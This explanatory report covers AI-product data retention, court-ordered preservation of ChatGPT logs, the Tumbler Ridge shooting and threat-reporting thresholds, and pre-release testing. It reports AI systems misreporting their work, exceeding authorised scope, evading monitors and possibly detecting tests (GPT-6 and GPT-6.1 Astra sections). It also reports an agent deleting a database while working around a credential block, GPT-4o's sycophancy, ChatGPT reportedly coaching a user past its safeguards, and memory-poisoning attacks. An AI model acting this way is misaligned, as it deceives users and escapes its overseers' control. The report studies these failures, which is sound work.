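Railway could restore PocketOS's bookings because it had kept backups at another site. Sears Home Services kept its customers' conversations, but left them in databases without a password. A company needs some records to work out why a refund went wrong, recognise a banned user who opens a second account or show a court what its product did. But thieves can steal whatever it keeps, courts can demand it and managers can put it to new uses.

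How much a record helps depends on what it contains and how old it is. Suppose Ruth complains that her £38 refund went to Martin. To find the cause, the software firm needs the order number she typed, the order number the model sent to the refund tool, the result of the ownership check, the model version and the time. It doesn't need the note about her surgery. Once the shop has settled the complaint, the firm needs little more than the amount, the date and the reason for the correction. The firm could therefore keep full conversations for 30 days and a short record of each payment for several years.

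Short records are also risky, because an investigator may later want a detail that nobody thought to keep. Several of ROGUE-AI's replications failed because such details were missing.

### Eight places where one message can survive

Ruth deletes the conversation about the kettle from her account page. It disappears from her screen, but several programs have already made their own copies of what she wrote.

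| Place | What it may hold about Ruth | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Her messages and the replies | The delete button |
| Memory | The note about her surgery and the back door | A separate deletion, because the note is no longer part of the chat |
| Search index | Passages from her email, and the lists of numbers that make them searchable | Removing both the passages and the numbers |
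| Cache | A recent copy of order 4417, kept to save time | Waiting for it to expire, or clearing it |
| Tool logs | The order lookup, the refund request and the results | Erasing the text while keeping the payment record |
| Abuse-review copies | Any message that a filter flagged | A decision by the reviewers that they no longer need it |
| Training sets | Her email, if the firm used it as an example | Removing the email, then retraining any model that learned from it |
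| Backups | Earlier versions of all of the above | Waiting until newer backups replace them |

Deleting one copy of a conversation leaves the others because each program files its copy under a different number. The chat history uses a conversation number, the memory uses a customer number, and the cache may use only an order number. Unless the software firm recorded which copies came from which conversation, nobody can be sure of finding them all. Other companies also hold some of the copies. The AI developer may have logged the text the model received, and the shop's owner can't delete anything from the developer's servers.

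A full deletion could go like this. Ruth signs in, so that a stranger can't erase her records, and asks the shop to remove everything it doesn't need. Software uses her customer number to delete the chat, the memory note, the index entries and the cached order the same day. The shop keeps the amount and date of the refund for its accounts. The tool logs lose their message text automatically after 30 days, and the AI developer's logs expire on a similar schedule. If each nightly backup lasts 35 days, a backup made just before the tool logs are cleared still contains Ruth's words for another 35. The last copy disappears after

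longest time in a live store + lifetime of its backups = 30 + 35 = 65 days.

A promise to delete data "within 30 days" is therefore accurate only if the copies in backups are also deleted by then. If the server fails on day 20 and the firm restores a backup from before Ruth's request, her conversation comes back. The firm needs a list of deletions to repeat after every restoration. The list should hold customer numbers and dates, but not the deleted text.

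Memory needs particular care because it influences later actions. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an agent may reuse a passing remark as if it were established knowledge, and cite attacks that plant false memories or extract private ones. A memory can also do damage without an attacker. If Ruth moves house and the assistant still tells couriers to use the back door, her parcels may end up with a stranger. Storing each memory with a source and an expiry date would limit the harm and leave less to steal.

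### Finding the right record for the right person

Retrieval can leak one user's data to another without anyone breaking in. If a shop's index contains every customer's emails and Ruth complains about a cracked kettle, the retriever may put Martin's email about a cracked toaster into the model's input because the two complaints are so similar.

The firm could tell the model never to mention other customers, but Martin's privacy would depend on the model following that instruction every time. It could instead let the retriever pick the five closest passages and have software discard any Ruth isn't allowed to see. This keeps Martin's email from the model, but all five passages might be from other people's records, leaving the assistant with nothing to work from. The better design uses the customer number from Ruth's sign-in to restrict the search to her own records and the shop's public documents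 before ranking any passages.

Permissions also change after the software builds the index. An employee may move to another department, or the owner may restrict a document that all staff could once open. If the index stores only the old permissions, the assistant will keep retrieving the document for people who have lost access. The software should check current permissions at each search. The same check should apply to summaries, since a summary of a restricted file can disclose as much as the file does.

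A cache can expose one customer's data to another. Suppose the product saves answers to common questions so that it doesn't have to run the model again. Ruth asks "Where is my order?" and the product stores the reply under the words of the question. Martin later asks the same thing and receives Ruth's delivery address. Storing each answer under the customer number as well as the question prevents this. A model trained on customers' emails may also reveal Ruth's address to anyone, which is harder to fix because software can't attach a permission to one fact inside the model.

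A tester can look for such leaks by planting an invented phrase in Martin's test record, signing in as Ruth and asking a thousand varied questions. The tester should search for the phrase in the retrieved passages and logs as well as the replies, because the system is faulty if the model receives Martin's data, even if it doesn't repeat it. If the phrase never appears in a thousand independent attempts, that would suggest a leak rate below 0.3%.

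Access control can't settle every case, because an assistant may be allowed to read a fact that it has no good reason to repeat. The shop's assistant can tell a courier to leave Ruth's parcel at the back door, but it shouldn't add that she is recovering from surgery. Privacy researchers call this standard contextual integrity, which means that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. OpenAI's example of the pregnant user who wants to change a restaurant booking applies the same standard.

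A test of contextual integrity has to score two errors. It gives the model a set of facts, a task and a recipient, and then checks whether the message includes anything that this recipient shouldn't receive and whether it leaves out anything the recipient needs. A model that tells the courier nothing has a perfect privacy score and fails to deliver the parcel. The test should also cover repeated use. If the assistant mentions the surgery in 1% of messages to couriers, the chance of at least one disclosure in 50 independent messages is

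1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

A result for a single message can therefore make an assistant with a long memory look safer than it is. Deleting the surgery note once Ruth has recovered eliminates the risk for later messages, however good or bad the model's judgment is.

### What OpenAI keeps

How long an AI developer keeps text can depend on which product a customer buys. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) set out the company's periods at the time:

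| Product | Who decides what to keep | When OpenAI removes it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Within 30 days of the user deleting the chat |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user | Within 30 days if the user deletes the chat or doesn't save it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The organisation's administrators | Within 30 days of deletion |
| API, through which other companies' software uses the models | The business, for data its application stores | After 30 days, for inputs and outputs in OpenAI's logs |
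| API with zero data retention | Nobody, since OpenAI doesn't log the text | Not applicable |

For a ChatGPT chat, the 30 days begin when the user deletes it. OpenAI can keep deleted consumer chats longer for legal or security reasons, and its other products that store text have an exception for legal requirements. Deletion is separate from training. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while consumers choose in their settings whether it may use their chats to improve ChatGPT.

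Zero retention would have one benefit for the kitchenware shop's supplier, because a thief who broke into OpenAI's logs wouldn't find Ruth's emails. But the setting covers only OpenAI's copies, so the software firm's tool logs, memory and search index would hold just as much as before. The firm would also become the only company able to reconstruct how a wrong refund happened. Under zero retention, a provider can still filter text as it passes through, but reviewers can't go back to an earlier conversation when a later one makes it look suspicious.

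### When a court stops deletion

OpenAI's deletion periods stopped applying to many users in May 2025 because of a copyright lawsuit. The *New York Times* and other news organisations accuse OpenAI of using their articles unlawfully, and they wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence. That January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had refused to order the company to preserve everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI opposed a requirement to preserve everything, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

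When the news organisations asked again, OpenAI still didn't tell the judge whether it would set deleted chats aside without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) then required the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law called for their deletion. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as ordinary API use. It didn't affect Enterprise, Edu or customers with zero retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored.

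The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It must also keep saving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news organisations identified, wherever the requests come from.

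OpenAI may therefore still hold, in its legal store, a copy of a chat that someone in Canada deleted in June 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could open that store, and only to meet legal obligations. The company called the original demand an overreach. The news organisations had a reasonable concern too, since a company accused of copying could otherwise keep deleting outputs that might prove the copying.

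The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over some of the logs it had kept. OpenAI wanted to search for conversations that involved the news organisations' work and produce only those. Wang instead ordered it to produce 20 million conversations, partly because logs without the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three protections she considered sufficient: cutting the number of conversations from tens of billions, removing identifying details, and limiting how the lawyers could use the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*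 that it complied.

Removing identifying details from a conversation is difficult because what people write can identify them even without their names. Software can strip a customer's name and number, but a neighbour may still recognise her from a message about surgery, a cracked kettle and a parcel at the back door of a house in Mill Lane. Limits on what lawyers may do with the logs therefore matter as much as removing these details.

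Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles. In July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegations that the company deleted conversation logs and hid for two years that it had tools for searching them. A company that deletes chats to avoid privacy complaints can therefore be accused of destroying evidence.

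A written deletion schedule that predates any dispute helps with both problems, because the company can show that it deleted data routinely. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant records. If it files its records by product, date and purpose, it can suspend deletion for a few categories and keep deleting the rest on schedule.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The strongest argument for keeping and reading users' conversations is that a conversation may reveal a plan to kill. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that police found her dead inside the school from an apparent self-inflicted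 gunshot wound. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. Taylor Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the system flagged her conversations several times that month.

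OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting, but the provincial government has questioned how promptly. According to the website Seek Your Sounds, the province says company representatives didn't mention the account at a planned meeting with its officials the day after the attack. OpenAI asked for a police contact the day after that meeting. When the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. It gave that account to the police as well.

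Storing more data would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because OpenAI already had the conversations, its software had flagged them, and its staff had read them. The failure, if it was one, lay in the threshold for telling the police or in how the reviewers applied it. Outsiders cannot judge this properly because only some of the conversations have become public. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist obtained some of them and found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. If so, better behaviour by the model might have mattered as much as a call to the police.

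British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. This allegation will be hard to prove because it depends on what the police would have done eight months before the shooting.

After the attack, OpenAI could tell investigators about the attacker's use of ChatGPT because it still had information from an account it had closed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether any should go to the police. Such a review is possible only if the flagged messages still exist. Finding a banned person's new account requires much less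 data, perhaps only a few details that link one account to another. These tasks justify keeping a small set of flagged records for longer, but not every user's chats.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. Under the company's revised criteria, reviewers can now treat violence as a real and imminent risk even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks of its automated systems' thresholds.

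O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. A new threshold doesn't affect old cases unless someone reviews them again, so Solomon's request was sensible. This also suggests that a company that keeps flagged conversations should reopen the most serious ones whenever it changes its criteria, and delete those it has cleared.

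OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known harmful material pick out conversations for trained staff to read in context. Staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Staff see limited user information inside secure systems, and users can appeal a ban.

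On 30 October OpenAI announced further changes to ChatGPT, which will give less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after repeated chats of this kind, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Users the company believes are under 18 will get less practical information about weapons.

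OpenAI also disclosed making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of those figures. Without data on outcomes, it's unclear whether the referrals are catching many dangerous people or sending police to many harmless ones.

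### Arguments over a duty to report

OpenAI makes these referrals under its own policy, which it can change at any time. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that the gap between the company's promises and how it carries them out is why enforceable duties are needed. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation if OpenAI didn't change quickly. Owen and Hayes want Canada's planned online harms law to cover consumer chatbots.

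Supporters of a duty to report threats can also point out that the company may be the only one that saw the warning. A school or a doctor could have noticed something about a violent teenager, but neither could read her chats. Many places already require or allow therapists to break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone. People confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and an AI developer has far more money than a therapist to spend on judging the danger.

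Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, a reviewer has a few pages of text and may not be able to tell a threat from a draft of a crime novel. OpenAI defended its caution about reporting users partly by arguing that reporting too readily can cause distress, for instance when police visit the account holder. People who fear such a visit may stop talking about violent thoughts, including those who would have accepted advice to get help.

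A hypothetical example illustrates the possible downside of a looser threshold. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 flagged accounts a quarter, and 20 belong to people who will attack someone.

| Threshold | Future attackers referred | Other people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 of 20 | 1% of 19,980, or about 200 |
| Looser | 15 of 20 | 5% of 19,980, or about 1,000 |

With the looser threshold, the company identifies five more attackers, but police also visit about 800 more people who would have hurt no one, or 160 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept 160 awkward visits to prevent a school shooting. But if police stop only one in ten of the attackers referred to them, preventing one attack takes 1,600 visits, and some of those will go badly. Whether a duty to refer is worthwhile depends heavily on what police do with a referral, and neither the company nor the legislature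 has published any measurements of that.

Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI reported this to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

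The lawyer's objection applies to retention as well as fairness. A violent sentence can mean one thing after a request for a short story and another after a question about a real person's routine. If a company refers someone, it should keep both sides of the whole exchange in a separate store until the case ends. Otherwise the normal deletion schedule might erase the messages that would clear an innocent user while the accusation still stands.

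The wording of a duty to report threats would also affect how much user data companies store. A law that punished only missed threats would encourage them to report anything doubtful and keep everything in case they needed to defend themselves. CIPPIC mentions reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations before anyone decides whether to call the police. This might prevent some mistaken referrals, but more people would read private chats.

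A duty could apply only to threats that a company knows about, or to every threat it could have found by searching. Under the narrower version, OpenAI would have had to decide what to do about the June 2025 account, because its staff had read the conversations, but a provider could still offer zero retention. The broader version would make zero retention very difficult to offer. It would also be a strange burden for the kitchenware shop. If an employee handling a refund reads a customer's threat to kill her own husband, the employee should call the police, but the shop shouldn't have to store and search every complaint in case one contains such a threat.

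## Whether harm to customers can be measured before release

A company that finds a fault before release doesn't have to compensate customers or search old conversations. The usual way to look for faults in a chatbot is to ask it a few thousand questions and score each answer. This works badly for the kitchenware shop's assistant, because "Your £38 is on its way" would get the same score even if the money had gone to Martin instead.

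### Checking the records as well as the reply

A test of the whole product starts with a copy of the shop's database, filled with invented orders. A second model plays the customer, Ruth, the assistant handles her case, and ordinary software compares the database with what it should now contain. Order 4417 should show one refund of £38, and every other order should be unchanged. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench scores agents this way. The software should also check the tool log, because the assistant could open Martin's record without changing the database.

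| What the assistant does | Does the reply read well? | Is the database correct? | Does the log show only permitted actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds Martin and tells Ruth her money is coming | Yes | No | No |
| Promises Ruth a refund and never issues it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens Martin's order by mistake, then refunds Ruth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refunds Ruth, but says she has 90 days to return anything else | Yes | Yes | Yes |

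To catch the last mistake, someone has to compare the reply with the current returns policy.

Sometimes nobody can say what the correct result is, for example when Ruth's photograph doesn't show whether the kettle was cracked on arrival. Lee and colleagues note that evaluators often compare an AI system with the people or software it replaces, which nobody formally certified either. The shop might show that its assistant makes no more wrong refunds than its staff did. That comparison would be useful, but it wouldn't cover mistakes staff rarely make, such as obeying an instruction hidden in an email.

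Some failures appear only over multiple interactions. Kasneci and Kasneci want testers to assess whole series of interactions, because an attacker can split a harmful request into several messages that each look harmless, and learn from each refusal. An assistant's memory can also cause failures without an attacker. To test for this, a tester could simulate ten conversations with a customer over a year, have her move house in the fourth, and check whether the assistant sends her parcel to the new address in the tenth.

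The software firm has to repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool. If it makes three changes at once, it also has to test them together, because they may cause harm only in combination, as OpenAI found in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users even when this encouraged their doubts, anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

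OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed memory and how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's first explanation, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

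The new version did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the ratings and habits of a small group of users who tried it with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it and company researchers were studying emotional reliance.

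Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. But that test, like the training, used thumbs-up ratings, so flattery was likely to raise the model's score in both.

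The update reached everyone on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over deception, invented answers, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but compared the longer one to a good report on a computer outage.

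The fault wasn't rare. OpenAI could probably have found it in a few hundred ordinary conversations if it had scored them for flattery.

### What system cards now measure

A system card is a public report on the tests that a developer ran on a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers much more than single answers:

- **Actions:** Some tests score what the model does with its tools as well as its final reply.
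- **Office work:** The model works in realistic browsers and office software, where it might make unauthorised payments, lose data, take more access than it needs or get around controls.
- **Persistent attackers:** An attacker revises its approach over several messages and attempts, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt.
- **Mental health:** Simulated users hold conversations that are difficult to handle well.
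- **Past work:** OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

OpenAI now publishes cards for some updates too. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to two other models, includes mental health simulations, prompt injection tests, checks on whether the models obey restrictions, and cases that users had flagged.

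The scores don't measure how often customers will be harmed. OpenAI chose hard examples for many of its tests, and ran its main safety tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, the company added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable everywhere, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested. It later corrected some of the health scores because it had set up those tests wrongly. The shop also can't learn from a card for GPT-6 Astra whether its supplier's refund tool checks who owns an order.

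Testing a model without its safeguards can reveal failures that the safeguards hide, though. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused one kind of dangerous request when the separate filters were off, although earlier models had refused it. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. With all safeguards on, the model had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the loss of one layer of protection.

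### Estimates of users in distress

A developer needs some idea of what its users are going through to decide which conversations to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of a crisis or of emotional dependence. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and the last column applies the 2025 percentages to that total.

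| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

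The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. The last column assumes that the percentages haven't changed since October 2025.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to estimate how common the problems were in real ChatGPT traffic. The company warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. A system that screens for something this rare will also flag many people who are well. Suppose 0.07% was the share of users the system flagged. If it caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, the true share would be about 0.025%, or 300,000 of 1.2 billion users. If it caught only half of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.02% of everyone else, the true share would be about 0.10%, or 1.2 million users.

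These estimates count people who show signs of distress, and ChatGPT may have harmed some of them, helped others and made no difference to the rest. To measure its effect, researchers would have to follow similar people who had used it differently. In a four-week trial with 981 participants in 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants largely chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

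OpenAI also measured how well ChatGPT responds. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers. The results don't conflict, because the baselines differ, but a company that saw only the first would probably be too optimistic. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

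### How many tests a rare harm requires

The rule used for the shop's 3,000 test refunds also applies to rare harms. After *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate, *p*, is below about 3/*n*.

Suppose ChatGPT seriously harmed one user in a million each week. With 1.2 billion users, that would be 1,200 people a week. If OpenAI simulated a week of use for 10,000 people, it would have a 1% chance of seeing any cases. Finding no cases would rule out rates above 3 in 10,000, but up to 360,000 people a week could still be harmed.

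To show that the rate is below one in a million, OpenAI would need 3 million simulated weeks without a failure. A person who spent ten minutes judging each week would need 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years. An automated grader would be much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one week in 1,000, it would produce 3,000 false alarms. If the true rate were one in a million, about three real failures would be mixed in with them.

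Testers can do much better if they know where the harm is likely to occur. The overall rate is

*p* = *r* × *h*,

where *r* is the share of users in a risky situation and *h* is the chance of harm in that situation. Suppose the harm affects only people with signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% is right. To keep *p* below one in a million, *h* has to be below about 1 in 700, which takes only 2,100 clean tests. Even if the true share were 0.10%, 3,000 would be enough. A software firm could use ROGUE-AI's rebuilt incidents in the same way, to test its agent in situations that have already caused harm.

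Simulated conversations can measure harm before release only if they resemble real ones and the testers can recognise the harm. Three million tests of the GPT-4o update would not have revealed the harm from its flattery if OpenAI had kept scoring flattery as a success. Simulated testing also doesn't work for a danger that nobody has thought of.

### What a company can learn after release

A company can look for unexpected dangers by releasing a product in stages, first to a few customers and then to more. The table shows the chance of finding at least one case of the same one-in-a-million harm within a week.

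| Who uses the product | Expected victims | Chance if every case comes to light | Chance if one case in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated users | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% of real users | 1.2 | 70% | 11% |
| 1% of real users | 12 | Over 99.9% | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,200 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Real customers also ask things that testers wouldn't think of. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and then to ChatGPT's paying users over the following days. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration wanted GPT-5.6 to reach customers one by one because of security concerns. But the first customers may not be typical, and how a large company with its own security staff uses a model won't show how the model responds to a lonely teenager.

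Small firms learn less from each stage. If the shop's supplier gives a new version to 10 of its 500 shops for a month, the assistant will pay about 2,000 refunds. If the error rate doubled, there would be about four wrong refunds instead of two. That difference is as hard to tell from bad luck as a single shop's yearly figures, so a trial of this size would reveal a problem only if the new version were much worse.

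Monitoring can catch problems that develop slowly or depend on a customer's own data. The firm might notice that wrong refunds rise each month as the assistant's memory fills with old notes. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't. The system card reports that the model sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to.

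**Rollback**, or returning to an earlier version, limits how long faults last but doesn't find them. If the one-in-a-million harm came from an update and the company reversed that update after four days, about 690 people would have been harmed in total, instead of 1,200 every week. Restoring an old model doesn't return lost money or remove false notes from an assistant's memory, so the company has to do that separately.

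**Incident reports** cover harm that happens outside the product. Ruth may see from her bank statement that her refund is missing, and someone who resigned on a chatbot's advice may regret it weeks later. The product's logs can look normal in both cases. Lawsuits over self-harm also reveal cases, but much later. The shop should be able to report a wrong refund to the software firm, and the firm should tell the AI developer if the model seems to be the cause.

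A company also has to decide which incidents are worth reporting. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its safety practices fit new Californian and European rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. A leaked address falls far below that threshold, so the software firm needs a much lower one, such as any disclosure of one customer's data to another.

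### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded what OpenAI calls its "scope authorization" by continuing without asking the user and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

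After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If the test had 300 independent cases, zero failures would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 1%. OpenAI also could not use the result to judge the next model, which needed its own tests.

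Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is hard to separate from unauthorised behaviour. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was being persistent when it looked for a way around its credential problem. But an agent that gives up at every obstacle isn't much use, so a release test has to include some obstacles the agent should overcome and others where it should stop and ask.

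Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as in users' hands. OpenAI had already required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use it widely.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

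### Is the delay worth it?

Critics of broad testing can point out that waiting also harms people. Suppose a new model would halve the wrong refunds across the supplier's 500 shops, from 100 a month to 50. If the firm spends a month testing it, 50 more refunds go wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Even after this testing, a company will probably miss a harm that affects one user in a million.

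The delay can be fairly short, though. The firm has to write its database checks only once and can then run them overnight after every change. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it first received access. Customers who expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October waited two and a half to seven weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched.

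Tests that miss the rarest harms are still useful, because many serious faults are common. The GPT-4o update affected ordinary conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in almost half of the cases in OpenAI's test. A few hundred well-chosen tests can find problems like these, and a few thousand can set a useful upper limit on the rate of rarer harms in situations the company already knows are dangerous.

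The critics are right that adding more general tests does little good when nobody knows what to look for. Going from 10,000 simulated users to 20,000 raises the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm from 1% to 2%, which hardly justifies another month's delay. The software firm would learn more by giving the new version to a few shops, with a low refund limit and a person checking every payment. It shouldn't do the same with a feature that could reveal customers' addresses, because no one can reverse a disclosure.

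## What courts and lawmakers have decided about responsibility

When tests miss a fault and someone loses money or gets hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. Few courts have decided this for AI products. Most of the lawsuits have so far produced only allegations and procedural orders, and many of the liability rules that politicians are discussing are not law.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). When Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply retroactively for a bereavement fare, a lower price for people travelling because of a death in the family. Another page on the website contradicted this, and Moffatt claimed the difference between the regular and bereavement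 fares.

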